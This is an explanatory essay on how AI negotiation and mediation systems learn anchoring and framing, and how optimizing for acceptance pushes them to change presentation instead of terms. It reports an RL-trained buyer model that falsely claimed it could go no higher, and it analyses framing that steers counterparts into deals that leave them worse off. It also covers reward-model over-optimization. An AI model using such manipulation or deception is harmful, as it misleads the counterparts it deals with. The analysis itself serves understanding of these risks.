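Ambitious openings lead to fewer deals and less satisfied counterparts. In the two experiments, buyers' anger was the best predictor of how unlikely they thought a deal was, accounting for 42% of the explained variation for the plant and 52% for the café. Finding the seller unpleasant came second for the café and third for the plant. But most of these buyers had another reason for pessimism, because three of the four opening prices for the plant were above the most they could pay and nothing had yet shown them that the seller might come down. The main analysis used predicted impasses, although an additional analysis of actual impasses gave similar results.

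Many studies of anchoring leave out impasses, because a negotiation without a deal has no final price. Leaving them out makes ambitious openings look better than they are. Suppose the agent negotiates with 100 suppliers like this one. When it opens at 94, 90 of them settle, at an average price of 97, and the manufacturer gains 13 per unit on each deal. When it opens at 85, the average price falls to 94 and the gain rises to 16, but by a standard conversion to odds, an effect of −0.42 would cut the number of deals from 90 to about 81. Among completed deals alone, the lower opening appears to be worth 3 more per unit. If each impasse counts as a gain of 0, the average gain across all 100 negotiations is 11.7 per unit with the higher opening and about 13.0 with the lower one, an advantage of 1.3.

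Dropping impasses can even make an anchor appear to lower prices when it doesn't. The suppliers who walk out after hearing 85 are probably the toughest bargainers. If those nine would otherwise have settled at 102, leaving them out lowers the average price from 97 to 96.4, even though none of the remaining 81 conceded more.

In a 2012 experiment, Schweinsberg and colleagues compared opening prices of £280 and £140. Among the 35 cases that ended in an agreed price, the higher opening gave the person who made it a very large advantage (g = 5.38). When the analysis included the impasses, the higher opening was a disadvantage (g = −0.50).

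Anchors can also backfire before or after the negotiation. A precise number such as 94.35 tends to pull counteroffers more strongly than a round one. But Lee and Loschelder found that people are less willing to start negotiating with someone who names a precise price, because they expect that person to be inflexible. Their evidence comes from six studies with 1,580 participants and from 11,203 real-estate records. Extreme prices also put people off by offending them. After the deal, people who received very ambitious offers are less willing to negotiate with the same person again. *Winning a battle but losing the war* (Maaravi and colleagues, 2014) raised this drawback of anchoring. The supplier's contract will come up for renewal again, and by then the supplier may have found a third buyer.

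### Moderate and indirect anchors

In the invented figures, the manufacturer should still prefer to open at 85, which would leave it worse off only if fewer than 74 of the 100 suppliers settled. But a system rewarded only for acceptances would score higher by opening at 94, because 90 suppliers would accept instead of 81 and a lower price would add nothing to its reward. Such a system would do better with an anchor that does not provoke anger, and several experiments suggest that the anchor need not be an offer.

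One kind of anchor is a figure that happens to be in the documents. Orr and Guthrie report that Rachlinski and Guthrie asked insurance professionals for the most they would pay to settle a car accident claim. Half read that the policy covered up to $150,000 and half that it covered up to $500,000. The injuries were the same and none of them wanted to pay the full limit, but the average maximum was $51,111 in the first group and $79,352 in the second. Another of Rachlinski and Guthrie's experiments with insurers found no significant effect. List prices work similarly, and in a study by Northcraft and Neale they swayed even estate agents' judgements of a house's value.

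A figure about someone's alternatives can also act as an anchor. In an experiment by Bottom and Paese, buyers of a used truck received a tip about what the seller could get from another purchaser. Those who heard $15,000 paid $18,110 on average, and those who heard $20,000 paid $19,733. Every pair reached a deal. But a buyer has good reason to consider the seller's alternative, so part of this difference may be a sensible response to the tip rather than anchoring.

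Alternatives may influence a negotiator even when they are worse than one the negotiator already has. Schaerer and colleagues (2016), in *Bargaining zone distortion in negotiations*, proposed that people with several alternatives aim lower than people with one, because each alternative is another low number to anchor on. In one of their experiments, going first helped negotiators who had a single alternative (g = 0.63) and hurt those who had several (g = −0.49). The agent could therefore try to lower the supplier's target by truthfully reminding them that two more buyers would pay 86 and 84, even though neither bid is useful to a supplier who can get 90.

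The agent might also mention an offer it has dropped: "I was going to offer 88, but I can go to 94." Bhatia and Gunia (2018), in *I was going to offer $10,000 but…*, call the retracted figure a phantom anchor. Negotiators who used one got better outcomes than those who made the same offer without it, according to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Using the Anchoring Heuristic to Make Impactful First Offers*. Their counterparts also found them more manipulative, so the tactic has some of the same social drawbacks as an extreme offer. The statement is a lie if the agent never considered 88. A proposal generator that writes many drafts could make it true by producing one at 88 and discarding it.

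The most direct evidence that anchors affect acceptance comes from showing people a worse offer first. Korobkin and Guthrie (1994), in *Opening Offers and Out-of-Court Settlement*, gave students a dispute over a defective car and a final settlement offer of $12,000. The seller had opened at $2,000 for some students and $10,000 for others. Those who had first seen $2,000 were more likely to accept the $12,000. Only the opening offer differed, so the change in acceptance came from presentation rather than better terms. They argued that the low opening had lowered the students' expectations, which made $12,000 look generous.

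The students could not walk out after the first offer, so all of them went on to consider the last one. This result therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding that ambitious openings lead to fewer deals. A worse option helps if the other side is still listening when the better one arrives. An opponent who makes an insulting offer risks driving the other side away before then. A mediating system that shows two drafts side by side, the first plainly worse, is less likely to do so, because nobody has to take the first draft as an insult.

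Fundraisers use a similar method, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique. They make a large request, expect a refusal, and follow it with the small one they wanted all along. Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced it in 1975. Genschow and colleagues repeated the original experiment in 2021 and got similar rates of compliance, according to FORRT's entry *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* in its replication database.

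People who agree to a request don't always follow through, though. The University at Buffalo (2012) summarised research on the technique with the example of someone who asks for a $500 loan, is refused, and then asks for $20. The technique works well at getting people to agree to lend the $20, but far less well at getting them to hand it over. A system rewarded on acceptance would score the same whether or not they handed over the money.

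## How does an AI system learn which proposals people will accept?

A proposal generator may use a frame or an anchor either because its designers programmed the tactic or because its acceptance model learned it from records of what people accepted and refused. The model can learn a tactic only if its input includes how each proposal was presented.

A terms-only acceptance model receives only the terms of an offer, such as price and delivery date. It therefore makes the same prediction whether the message describes a given price as "6 below your current price" or "4 above your best alternative". A text-reading acceptance model receives the whole message, so it can make a different prediction for each wording.

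### Estimating acceptance from past offers

Suppose the buying agent has records of five earlier offers to similar suppliers, who refused 92 and 93 and accepted 94, 95 and 96. A simple count gives a price of 94 a 100% chance of acceptance, because the only supplier offered that price took it. Kernel density estimation is more cautious because it also counts offers at nearby prices, with less weight. It replaces each record with a bell-shaped bump centred on its price. If the bumps have a standard deviation of 1, the accepted offers have a combined weight of 1.74 at a price of 94 and the refused offers 0.74. The estimated chance of acceptance is therefore 1.74 out of 2.48, or about 70%. At 93 it is about 32%.

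KBAgent, a negotiation program that Oshrat, Lin and Kraus introduced in 2009, used kernel density estimation to learn from past negotiations between people. Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues, in *NegoChat-A*, describe how it ranks every possible deal, o, before it makes an offer:

QOValue(o) = min{A(o), B(o)}

A(o) = rank₁(o) × lu₁(o)

B(o) = [lu₁(o) + lu₂(o)] × rank₂(o)

The subscript 1 stands for the agent and 2 for the other party. A deal's rank is its place in a party's order of preference, scaled so that the best deal gets 1. Its Luce number, lu, is the deal's score for that party divided by the total score of all possible deals. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that people choose an option with a probability proportional to its value, so the number is a rough estimate of how likely a party is to choose the deal. A(o) measures how good the deal is for the agent, and B(o) estimates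 how acceptable it is to the other party. Using the lower of these two values rules out deals that do badly on either measure.

The table applies the formula to five prices the buying agent might offer. The manufacturer's score is 110 minus the price, and the supplier's score is the price minus 90.

| Price | Manufacturer's gain | Supplier's gain | A(o) | B(o) | QOValue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
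| 92 | 18 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 96 | 14 | 6 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 104 | 6 | 14 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 108 | 2 | 18 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The agent would start at 96, which has the highest value. KBAgent then works down its list as the rounds pass. To decide how far to concede at each stage, it uses the average score of the deals in its records that people accepted. Its predictions therefore depend on timing as well as terms. In the negotiations it was built for, both sides lost points for delay, so the timing partly changed what a deal was worth.

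The formula doesn't include wording, but the wording of past offers still affects what a terms-only model learns. Suppose half the suppliers who got an offer of 94 read that it was above their best alternative, and 80% of them accepted. The other half read that it was below their current price, and 60% accepted. The model would learn that an offer of 94 has a 70% chance of acceptance. The agent could not use this model to choose which description to send, whereas a text-reading model trained on the full messages could learn both acceptance rates.

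### An anchor added by hand

KBAgent makes one complete offer every two minutes and never proposes terms for a single issue. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that this worked poorly in chat because people like to settle issues one at a time. Their 2015 program, NegoChat-A, ranks deals the same way KBAgent does but bargains differently.

The program opens with a complete offer, which serves as an anchor. It chooses the deal that scores highest for itself among those that give it at least as much as KBAgent's offer for that round without leaving the other party much worse off. If the person doesn't accept, the program works through the unsettled issues in the order people usually discuss them, which it learned from 16 practice pairs. If 25 seconds pass without an offer from either side, it sends another complete offer as a new anchor. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this "reanchoring", and chose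 the interval by trial and error because people disliked more frequent offers.

The researchers tested both programs on 126 Israelis, mostly students, who did not know they were dealing with a machine. Each pair negotiated a job contract covering salary, duties, a company car, pension, promotion and hours, with 1,296 possible deals and a limit of 30 minutes. NegoChat-A averaged 464 points to KBAgent's 410 when the programs played the job candidate, and 407 to 356 when they played the employer. NegoChat-A also finished about five or six minutes sooner in each role. All these differences were statistically significant.

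As the candidate, NegoChat-A outperformed KBAgent mostly by getting better terms. In completed deals, it averaged 485 points to KBAgent's 435, while the people negotiating against it averaged 342, compared with 378 for those facing KBAgent. The two agents reached agreement at similar rates, NegoChat-A in 31 of 33 negotiations and KBAgent in 25 of 27. As the employer, NegoChat-A reached 30 deals out of 33, compared with KBAgent's 25 out of 30, and its lead in points within completed deals was not statistically significant.

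Anchors can account for only a modest part of this gain. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared three versions of their program as the candidate. The version without anchors averaged 452 points, the one with only an opening anchor 467, and the one that also used reanchoring 470. Taken at face value, anchors supplied 18 of the 60 points by which the full version beat KBAgent, most of them from the opening anchor. But none of the differences between the three versions was statistically significant, and the version with only an opening anchor took part in just 16 negotiations. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that both versions with anchors beat KBAgent by a statistically significant margin, while the version without them did not. This is weak evidence for anchoring, because it does not show that the versions with anchors beat the one without.

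Even those 18 points may not all come from anchoring. When a person objects to one part of a complete offer, NegoChat-A treats all the other parts as agreed. A complete opening offer may therefore help the program because issues the person just didn't mention count as settled.

Rosenfeld and colleagues added an anchor because earlier research suggested that anchors work on people, not because of the acceptance estimates. To make an offer, the program picks a random sentence from those that people typed for the same purpose in training chats. One of these argued that a good salary was "mandatory" because working conditions affect performance, while others simply named the figure. The program has no way to learn which version works better.

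### Asking a language model to play the other side

A designer without records of human decisions can ask a language model to estimate acceptance. Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, did this for an agent that divides three kinds of camping supplies with a partner. The agent asks about the partner's priorities, and checks whether the partner's latest offer is fair and whether it is more generous or greedier than the one before. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest value of a weighted sum within fixed limits. The sum is:

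own score + (1 − s) × partner's score

Here s is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how selfish the offer should be, and a cap limits the agent's own score. The agent raises s to about 0.9 against a greedy partner and lowers it to about 0.3 for a generous one. It generates a list of candidate offers by solving the problem many times with slightly different values of s and the cap.

A language model playing the partner then rates each candidate five times. Three-quarters of the acceptance score depends on how much the partner would get, and one-quarter on how useful the offer is to the partner as a step towards its ideal deal. The agent adds a score for how well the offer fits a bargaining tactic, and makes the offer with the highest weighted total. The acceptance score covers the division of supplies and the course of the bargaining, so the agent doesn't use it to compare wordings of the same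 offer. Kwon and colleagues leave tactics based on language for later work. They did instruct the agent to open ambitiously and concede gradually, so the anchor in this system also came from its designers.

Its results show how giving weight to predicted acceptance can affect negotiations when an agent cannot choose its wording. In simulations against another language model, an agent that gave acceptance no weight and chose only by tactics ended 31% of negotiations without a deal. An agent that chose only by predicted acceptance ended 3% that way, and its partner's average score in completed deals rose from 14.7 to 17.6, so it won agreement largely by offering better terms. The agent itself did best with a weight of 0.35 on acceptance, when 11% of negotiations failed. Its partner then averaged only 12.7 in completed deals, less than with no weight on acceptance, so more generous terms cannot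 explain the lower failure rate. Better-chosen intermediate offers might explain it, but the failure rate did not fall steadily as the weight rose, so part of the pattern may be chance.

Kwon and colleagues had six bargaining experts each read 50 excerpts from the simulations and rate from 1 to 4 how well a reply served the negotiator's own goals. ASTRA's replies averaged 2.91 and those of its simulated partner 1.98. The ratings suggest that the agent makes shrewd moves, but they can't show whether its acceptance scores match what people would accept, because no people negotiated with the agent.

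### Predicting votes on a text

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine makes its predictions from free text. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it to write statements that a divided group could endorse, and they describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of democracy emphasizes reasoned public discussion.

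In a typical session, five people privately write short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine then produces a group statement in three steps:

1. A language model, the generator, uses the opinions to write a number of candidate statements, for example 32.
2. A second language model, the personalized reward model, takes each member's opinion together with each candidate and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
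3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner, as if the group had held an election.

The members rank the best candidates themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The machine uses these to draft revised statements, and the members vote again.

The reward model learned from participants' rankings of statements in earlier sessions, and the generator learned from the statements they rated highly. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. They also note that their fairly small reward model worked better than a much larger general-purpose language model, mainly because they had trained it on human preferences for this task. This is a reason for caution about systems like ASTRA, which rely on a general-purpose model to play the other party.

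The voting rule satisfies independence of clones, which means that near-copies of a statement can't split its votes and let a less popular one win. The generator can therefore offer many versions of the same compromise without reducing that compromise's chance of winning. If two versions commit the group to the same things, any difference in their ranking must come from how they are presented.

The reward model has no separate inputs for wording and substance. It may predict a higher rank for a candidate statement because the statement includes a condition that a member asked for, puts that member's concern first, or has a warmer tone. This helps it predict votes, since people also respond to the whole text. But the prediction does not show how much of a statement's support comes from what it commits people to.

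The table compares the four systems.

| System | Source of the acceptance estimates | What the estimates depend on | How the system arrives at its wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBAgent | Past negotiations between people | Terms and timing | Menus, in its original form |
| NegoChat-A | KBAgent's method | Terms and timing | Random choice among sentences people had typed |
| ASTRA | A language model playing the partner | Terms and the course of the bargaining | A language model writes up the chosen offer |
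| Habermas Machine | People's rankings of statements | Each member's opinion and the full text | The generator drafts, and predicted votes choose |

### What people endorsed, and why

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, and they endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. The mediators were not professionals, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced mediator.

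The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and length affected how participants ranked and rated them. If length counts as presentation, then presentation explains at least some of the ratings, though a longer statement may also cover more positions. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more after a statistical correction for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They found no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority.

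The criticisms that members wrote provide better evidence that substance matters. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Groups ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher, even after a correction for length. Members can ask for a change of tone as well as position, but their criticisms at least come from them rather than from a prediction about them.

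Members' views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of an issue and the percentage on the other. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average after sessions with the machine. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. A later online assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, produced a similar increase in agreement.

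A system that seeks endorsement might write for the majority. In a computer analysis of the texts, the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of the group, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. People's views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The analysis placed each text on a scale from agreement to disagreement with the question, so it could detect a change of position but would largely miss a vaguer promise or a better-chosen comparison.

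### Is agreement the right target?

In a May 2025 letter to *Science*, summarized in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned why participants rated the machine's statements so highly. They argued that people may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, and that this trust may have rested on a misunderstanding of how it ranks statements or how its developers tuned it. They called for research into how such perceptions affect the outcome. If they are right, participants endorsed the statements partly because of their apparent author. Mediators use the same effect when they present one party's idea as their own.

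The 2026 discussion by Tessler and colleagues does not name Cohen and Kugelberg, but it is relevant to their point. Tessler and colleagues worry more about the opposite reaction, in which people distrust an algorithm even when it does well. One remedy they propose would help with both problems. The system would show participants the rankings it had predicted for them and let them correct any mistakes. Participants would then know more about what they were trusting, though this would not reveal how much trust contributed to the original results.

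In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but objects to the idea of producing consensus by machine. Volpe thinks a consensus generator raises problems about the nature of the agreement, whose moral views it includes, and the kind of rationality built into it.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, a longer critique also from 2025, Palomo Hernández argues that the machine treats agreement as a necessary result when it should be only a possible one. On this reading, Habermas wanted people to enter a discussion open to agreement, but did not make agreement the goal, and even called consensus "unattainable". The machine's design doesn't let a group conclude that its positions are irreconcilable, because the vote produces a winner even if participants rate every statement poorly. In the price negotiation, this would be like asking the supplier which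 of the agent's offers it liked best without letting it reject them all.

The developers reply that common ground need not mean a single shared opinion. A statement can describe both where a group agrees and where it disagrees, and they add that people can reject whatever the machine proposes. This answers part of the objection, since an honest account of a disagreement can win wide endorsement. But it does not make the system favor such an account over a smoother text that people would endorse more.

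Palomo Hernández also objects that participants write and vote alone, without having to defend their views to one another. In Palomo Hernández's view, the machine takes preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should help people decide what to prefer. Many participants in the experiments did change their views, which complicates the objection, but they did so after reading statements selected for predicted endorsement, without having argued with anyone. The developers defend private participation as protection against social pressure, but concede that participants may miss out on the trust and empathy that people build face to face.

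The developers also identify three risks. The reward model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English, which would distort their simulated votes. Participants may learn to misstate their opinions to pull the result their way. In large groups, a system that maximizes endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Such statements would win agreement by dropping commitments. The developers write that a mediator should not manipulate people into agreement, but the generator, the reward model and the voting rule contain no test for manipulation.

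A more recent design gives predicted endorsement less power. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes choosing the statement with the highest value of:

a × endorsement + b × coverage + c × diversity − d × erasure

Coverage measures how well the statement reflects each main cluster of opinions, diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters, and erasure measures how much of the most important criticism it leaves out. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree beforehand on limits for the four weights. The system would also link each clause to the contributions behind it, and participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them.

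The design would penalize a bland statement that won endorsement by leaving out what people cared about. It offers less protection against a change of framing, because its measures of coverage, diversity and erasure compare the statement's language with that of the contributions. Two framings with the same content could score almost equally on all three, and the choice between them would then depend on predicted endorsement. Zaghouani presents the design as a blueprint and has not yet tested it on people.

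## Why would an optimizer change the presentation instead of the terms?

A proposal generator with a text-reading acceptance model can search over the terms of a proposal, x, and its presentation, f, at the same time. Let a(x, f) be the probability that the other party accepts, and g(x) what the deal is worth to the generator's principal. If the principal gets nothing from an impasse, the generator looks for the proposal with the highest value of:

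expected gain = a(x, f) × g(x)

The presentation affects only the first factor, a. If the buying agent raises its price, a goes up but g goes down, whereas switching to a better frame raises a without changing g. So at any price, the agent does best with the frame that has the highest acceptance.

Economists have studied the same problem with human sellers and employers. In *Contracts with Framing* (Salant and Siegel, 2018), a seller chooses products, prices and a frame together to maximize profit. *Strategic Framing in Contracts* (Hilken, De Jaegher and Jegers, 2013) describes a case where the base wage is both a term and a frame. A loss-averse employee treats it as the reference point, so bonuses count as gains and penalties as losses. The employer therefore chooses the base wage partly to set that reference point, and in one version of the model always does best by using bonuses.

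### How a better frame lowers the price

To put numbers on the supplier's case, suppose its chance of accepting follows a logistic curve:

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−v/5))

Here v is the offer's value to the supplier, measured from the reference point with losses counting double. An offer worth 0 has an even chance of acceptance, and the 5 sets how quickly that chance changes as v moves away from 0. These numbers are invented. The formula assumes that the supplier compares the offer only with the figure in the message, which maximizes the frame's effect. The manufacturer's gain is 110 minus the price.

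| Price | Chance of acceptance, compared with 100 | Manufacturer's expected gain | Chance of acceptance, compared with 90 | Manufacturer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 10.4 |
| 94 | 0.08 | 1.3 | 0.69 | 11.0 |
| 97 | 0.23 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.88 | 8.8 |
| 103 | 0.65 | 4.5 | 0.93 | 6.5 |

If the supplier compares offers with its current price, the agent's best offer is 100, which the supplier accepts half the time. If the supplier compares offers with its other buyer's price of 90, the agent's best offer is about 94, which the supplier accepts 69% of the time. To get 69% acceptance when the supplier uses its current price for comparison, the agent would have to offer 104.

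Changing the frame while keeping the price at 100 raises the manufacturer's expected gain from 5.0 to 8.8, and cutting the price to 94 then raises it to 11.0. The cut helps because acceptance is already likely under the new frame, so the last few units of price add little to the chance of acceptance. Under the comparison with 100, raising the price from 99 to 100 increases that chance by a quarter, from 0.40 to 0.50, and reduces the manufacturer's gain from an accepted deal by an eleventh. Under the comparison with 90, raising the price from 94 to 95 increases the chance by about 6% and reduces the gain by about 6%, so the agent has no reason to offer more.

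The supplier accepts more often, but its expected gain over selling to the other buyer falls from 5.0 to 2.8. The two companies' combined gain rises from 10.0 to 13.8 because fewer negotiations fail, but the manufacturer's gain rises by even more. The supplier is worse off because of the price cut. If the agent had changed the frame and still paid 100, the supplier's expected gain would have risen to 8.8.

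### An anchor that sells a bad deal

At 94 the supplier is at least better off than with no deal, since it could have sold the same goods for 90. Now suppose the agent opens at 80 and the supplier adopts that anchor as its reference point. A later offer of 88 looks like a gain of 8, and the formula gives it a 0.83 chance of acceptance, although the supplier would be better off refusing. The chance would have been 0.31 if the supplier had measured the offer from 90, and less than 0.01 if it had measured from 100.

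The manufacturer's expected gain is 18.3 at 88, compared with the 11.0 it could get with the truthful comparison with 90. The agent could do slightly better at about 86.5. The supplier's outside option matters to the search only if it affects acceptance. Here it doesn't, so the search continues below 90.

Real anchors are probably much weaker than the one in this example, which replaces the reference point completely. In de Haan and Linde's bargaining experiment, a change in the anchor moved the producer's price by only about a fifth as much. A supplier who already has a firm bid of 90 may also walk out on hearing 80. The example therefore exaggerates how often such a deal would go through, but an optimizer would look for the suppliers and moments where it does.

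### A mediator with no stake in the price

A mediating system rewarded only for agreement has no g in its formula. It maximizes the probability that both parties accept, which is the product of their separate chances if they decide independently:

chance of agreement = a₁(x, f₁) × a₂(x, f₂)

A mediator can still have a reason to prefer framing, even though it gives up nothing by improving the terms, because terms that are better for one party are often worse for the other. Suppose both companies compare the new price with today's 100. At 100, each has a 0.50 chance of accepting, so the chance of agreement is 0.25. At 97, the manufacturer's chance rises to 0.65, but the supplier's falls to 0.23, and the chance of agreement falls to 0.15. No other price gives a higher chance of agreement than 100.

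A trade between terms can make agreement more likely. If prompt payment is worth 4 per unit to the supplier and costs the manufacturer 1, a price of 97.5 with prompt payment leaves each 1.5 better off than today. The chance of agreement rises to 0.33 if both sides judge the package as a whole. But the mediator has to learn what each side cares about to find such a trade, and often none exists.

The mediator can make agreement more likely while keeping the price at 100. If the supplier is led to compare that price with 90 and the manufacturer to compare it with 110, each party's chance of accepting rises to 0.88, and the chance of agreement rises to 0.78.

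Changing the presentation is easier in separate conversations, because neither party sees what the other reads. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a reward based on profit to train a selling agent. The agent bargained with several simulated buyers, each of whom saw only its own messages, and it learned to use price anchors. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, shows the whole group the same statements, so it can't give each member a private comparison.

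*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) uses a model to show a limit on what such a mediator can achieve by talking. In the model, two parties may fight if neither gives way, and each is unsure how determined the other is. A neutral mediator who cares only about preventing a fight has an incentive to tell each side that its opponent won't back down, whether or not that is true. The parties know this, so they don't believe the mediator. A party believes such a warning only from a mediator who is partly on its side.

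By the same reasoning, a supplier should doubt a mediating system that writes "the manufacturer will go no higher". Framing avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the supplier trusting the system. The supplier can check that the other buyer pays 90, and checking will only fix its attention on that number.

The mediator's incentive is most dangerous when no deal should happen. Suppose the goods are worth only 88 to the manufacturer, while the supplier can still get 90 elsewhere. A price of 89 leaves each of them 1 worse off than no deal. If both compare that price with their outside options, the chance of agreement is 0.16. But if the mediator first shows the supplier a draft at 80 and the manufacturer a draft at 98, and these become their reference points, the chance rises to 0.74.

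### Selection without intent

This can happen without any intent to manipulate. Suppose the agent's language model writes a message that mentions only the 90 in one draft out of eight, because people sometimes write that way. If the agent sends its first draft, the supplier sees this frame 12.5% of the time. If the agent instead writes several drafts and sends the one with the highest predicted acceptance, and drafts with this frame score highest, the supplier sees it 66% of the time with eight drafts and 99% of the time with 32. The language model is the same in all three cases and was never instructed to use the frame.

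Presentation's share of the improvement depends on how the drafts differ. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for a score that is the sum of two independent parts, true quality and random noise. If both are normally distributed, selecting for a high score improves each part in proportion to its variance. The same arithmetic applies to terms and presentation. If the standard deviation in predicted acceptance due to presentation is twice that due to terms, presentation has four times the variance and accounts for four-fifths of the improvement. If the principal has fixed the price at 94 and every other term, presentation accounts for all of the improvement.

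Some variety in wording is deliberate. The Habermas Machine's developers only stopped its generator from proposing exact duplicates. In their later discussion, Tessler and colleagues recommend that candidates "explore different framings and compromises" so that the system can rank them. This gives the reward model better compromises to rank and more ways of presenting each one.

Training can have the same effect as selection. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a language model to buy products from another language model. The buyer earned more reward the further the price fell below its budget. It earned nothing if the two models reached no deal, and was penalized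 if it exceeded its budget or broke the required format. The researchers neither told it to use anchors nor rewarded it for any particular wording.

Before training, the buyer tended to open close to its budget. It learned to open much lower in the first dozen rounds, and later to support low openings with persuasive messages. On products it had not trained on, its share of the available gain in completed deals rose from 24% to 84%, and 92% of negotiations ended in a deal, up from 73%. The sellers agreed more often but got a smaller share of the gain, as in the supplier example.

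One product had a list price of $70, and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon went up to $56. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and closed at $30, after writing "I can go no higher". That was false, because it had $26 of its budget left. The reward had no term for honesty, so a false statement that closed a cheap deal earned as much as a true one.

The sellers were language models, so the experiment can't show how people would respond. It also doesn't separate the effect of better bargaining from that of better presentation, because the buyer chose its prices and its words together. The experimenters prevented sellers from accepting prices below their costs, which ruled out deals like the one at 88.

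### Search also finds the acceptance model's mistakes

The argument so far assumes that the acceptance model correctly predicts what people would do. In practice its predictions are imperfect, and a generator that searches for high scores also finds proposals that the model rates too highly. Goodhart's law describes the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

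Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large reward model, a model that scores responses, stand in for people. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, then selected responses that scored well on a small model and checked how the large one rated them. The true score rose at first and then fell. When they generated n responses and picked the best, the improvement in the true score followed:

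R = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n) measures how far selection has moved the output from what the language model would normally write. The formula reaches its maximum at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

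Ordinary random noise would make the true score rise more slowly than the predicted one, not make it fall. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by looking at the highest-scoring drafts. When the winner is chosen from 64 drafts, about half of the winners score in the top 1% of what the generator would produce, so a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail on the drafts that win. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution regardless of a draft's quality, more drafts keep helping. If very large errors are fairly common, the winners eventually become no better than a random draft. If the errors are largest for bad drafts, the winners can become worse than a random draft.

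It is less clear how often this happens. Gui and colleagues found few such failures in sets of 32 real responses to questions with checkable answers, and all of them were in code generation. In a separate test, one reward model scored mathematics answers without seeing the questions. Accuracy was highest when the model picked the best of 4 answers and about six percentage points lower when it picked the best of 256. A generator that picks from 32 drafts may therefore be little affected by this problem. But these results may not carry over to proposals, because it is harder to check whether a supplier will sign than whether a mathematics answer is correct.

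The amount of human data also limits how much selection a model can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the earlier design with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that improvement grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the divergence K (the square of d above) and log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. A developer who searches harder than the data supports risks rewarding the model's errors.

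Models that judge responses make some predictable errors. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more structured or fuller of jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. They compared several models' choices with the majority verdict of three people. The models disagreed with the majority in 39% of cases, and reward models disagreed in more than half of the cases testing vagueness and jargon. The training data seems to be part of the cause. When only one of two responses used jargon, annotators had picked the one with jargon 54% of the time, and the models greatly amplified this slight preference.

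An agent searching with such a model might send the supplier a vague, technical message that scores well but doesn't persuade them. Correcting one bias may also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized a language model for long answers during training. Its answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Similarly, if the buying agent's developers banned comparisons with the 90, the agent would switch to whichever other presentation scored best.

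*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can identify which response suits a particular user, provides some evidence on the other side. The reward models' preferences held when a language model reworded every response without changing its meaning. But the responses in each pair differed in how well they met the user's needs, a difference in substance that drafts with identical terms don't have.

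The acceptance model's mistakes are also easier for a developer to notice than true presentation effects. If the model wrongly predicts that people like jargon, fewer people accept than predicted, and the developer can retrain it on the refusals. If it correctly predicts that people respond to "4 above your best alternative", acceptances match the prediction and the system seems to work. More data makes the model better at finding such frames. Research on over-optimization usually treats human approval as the truth the model should match, so it doesn't count these effects as errors.

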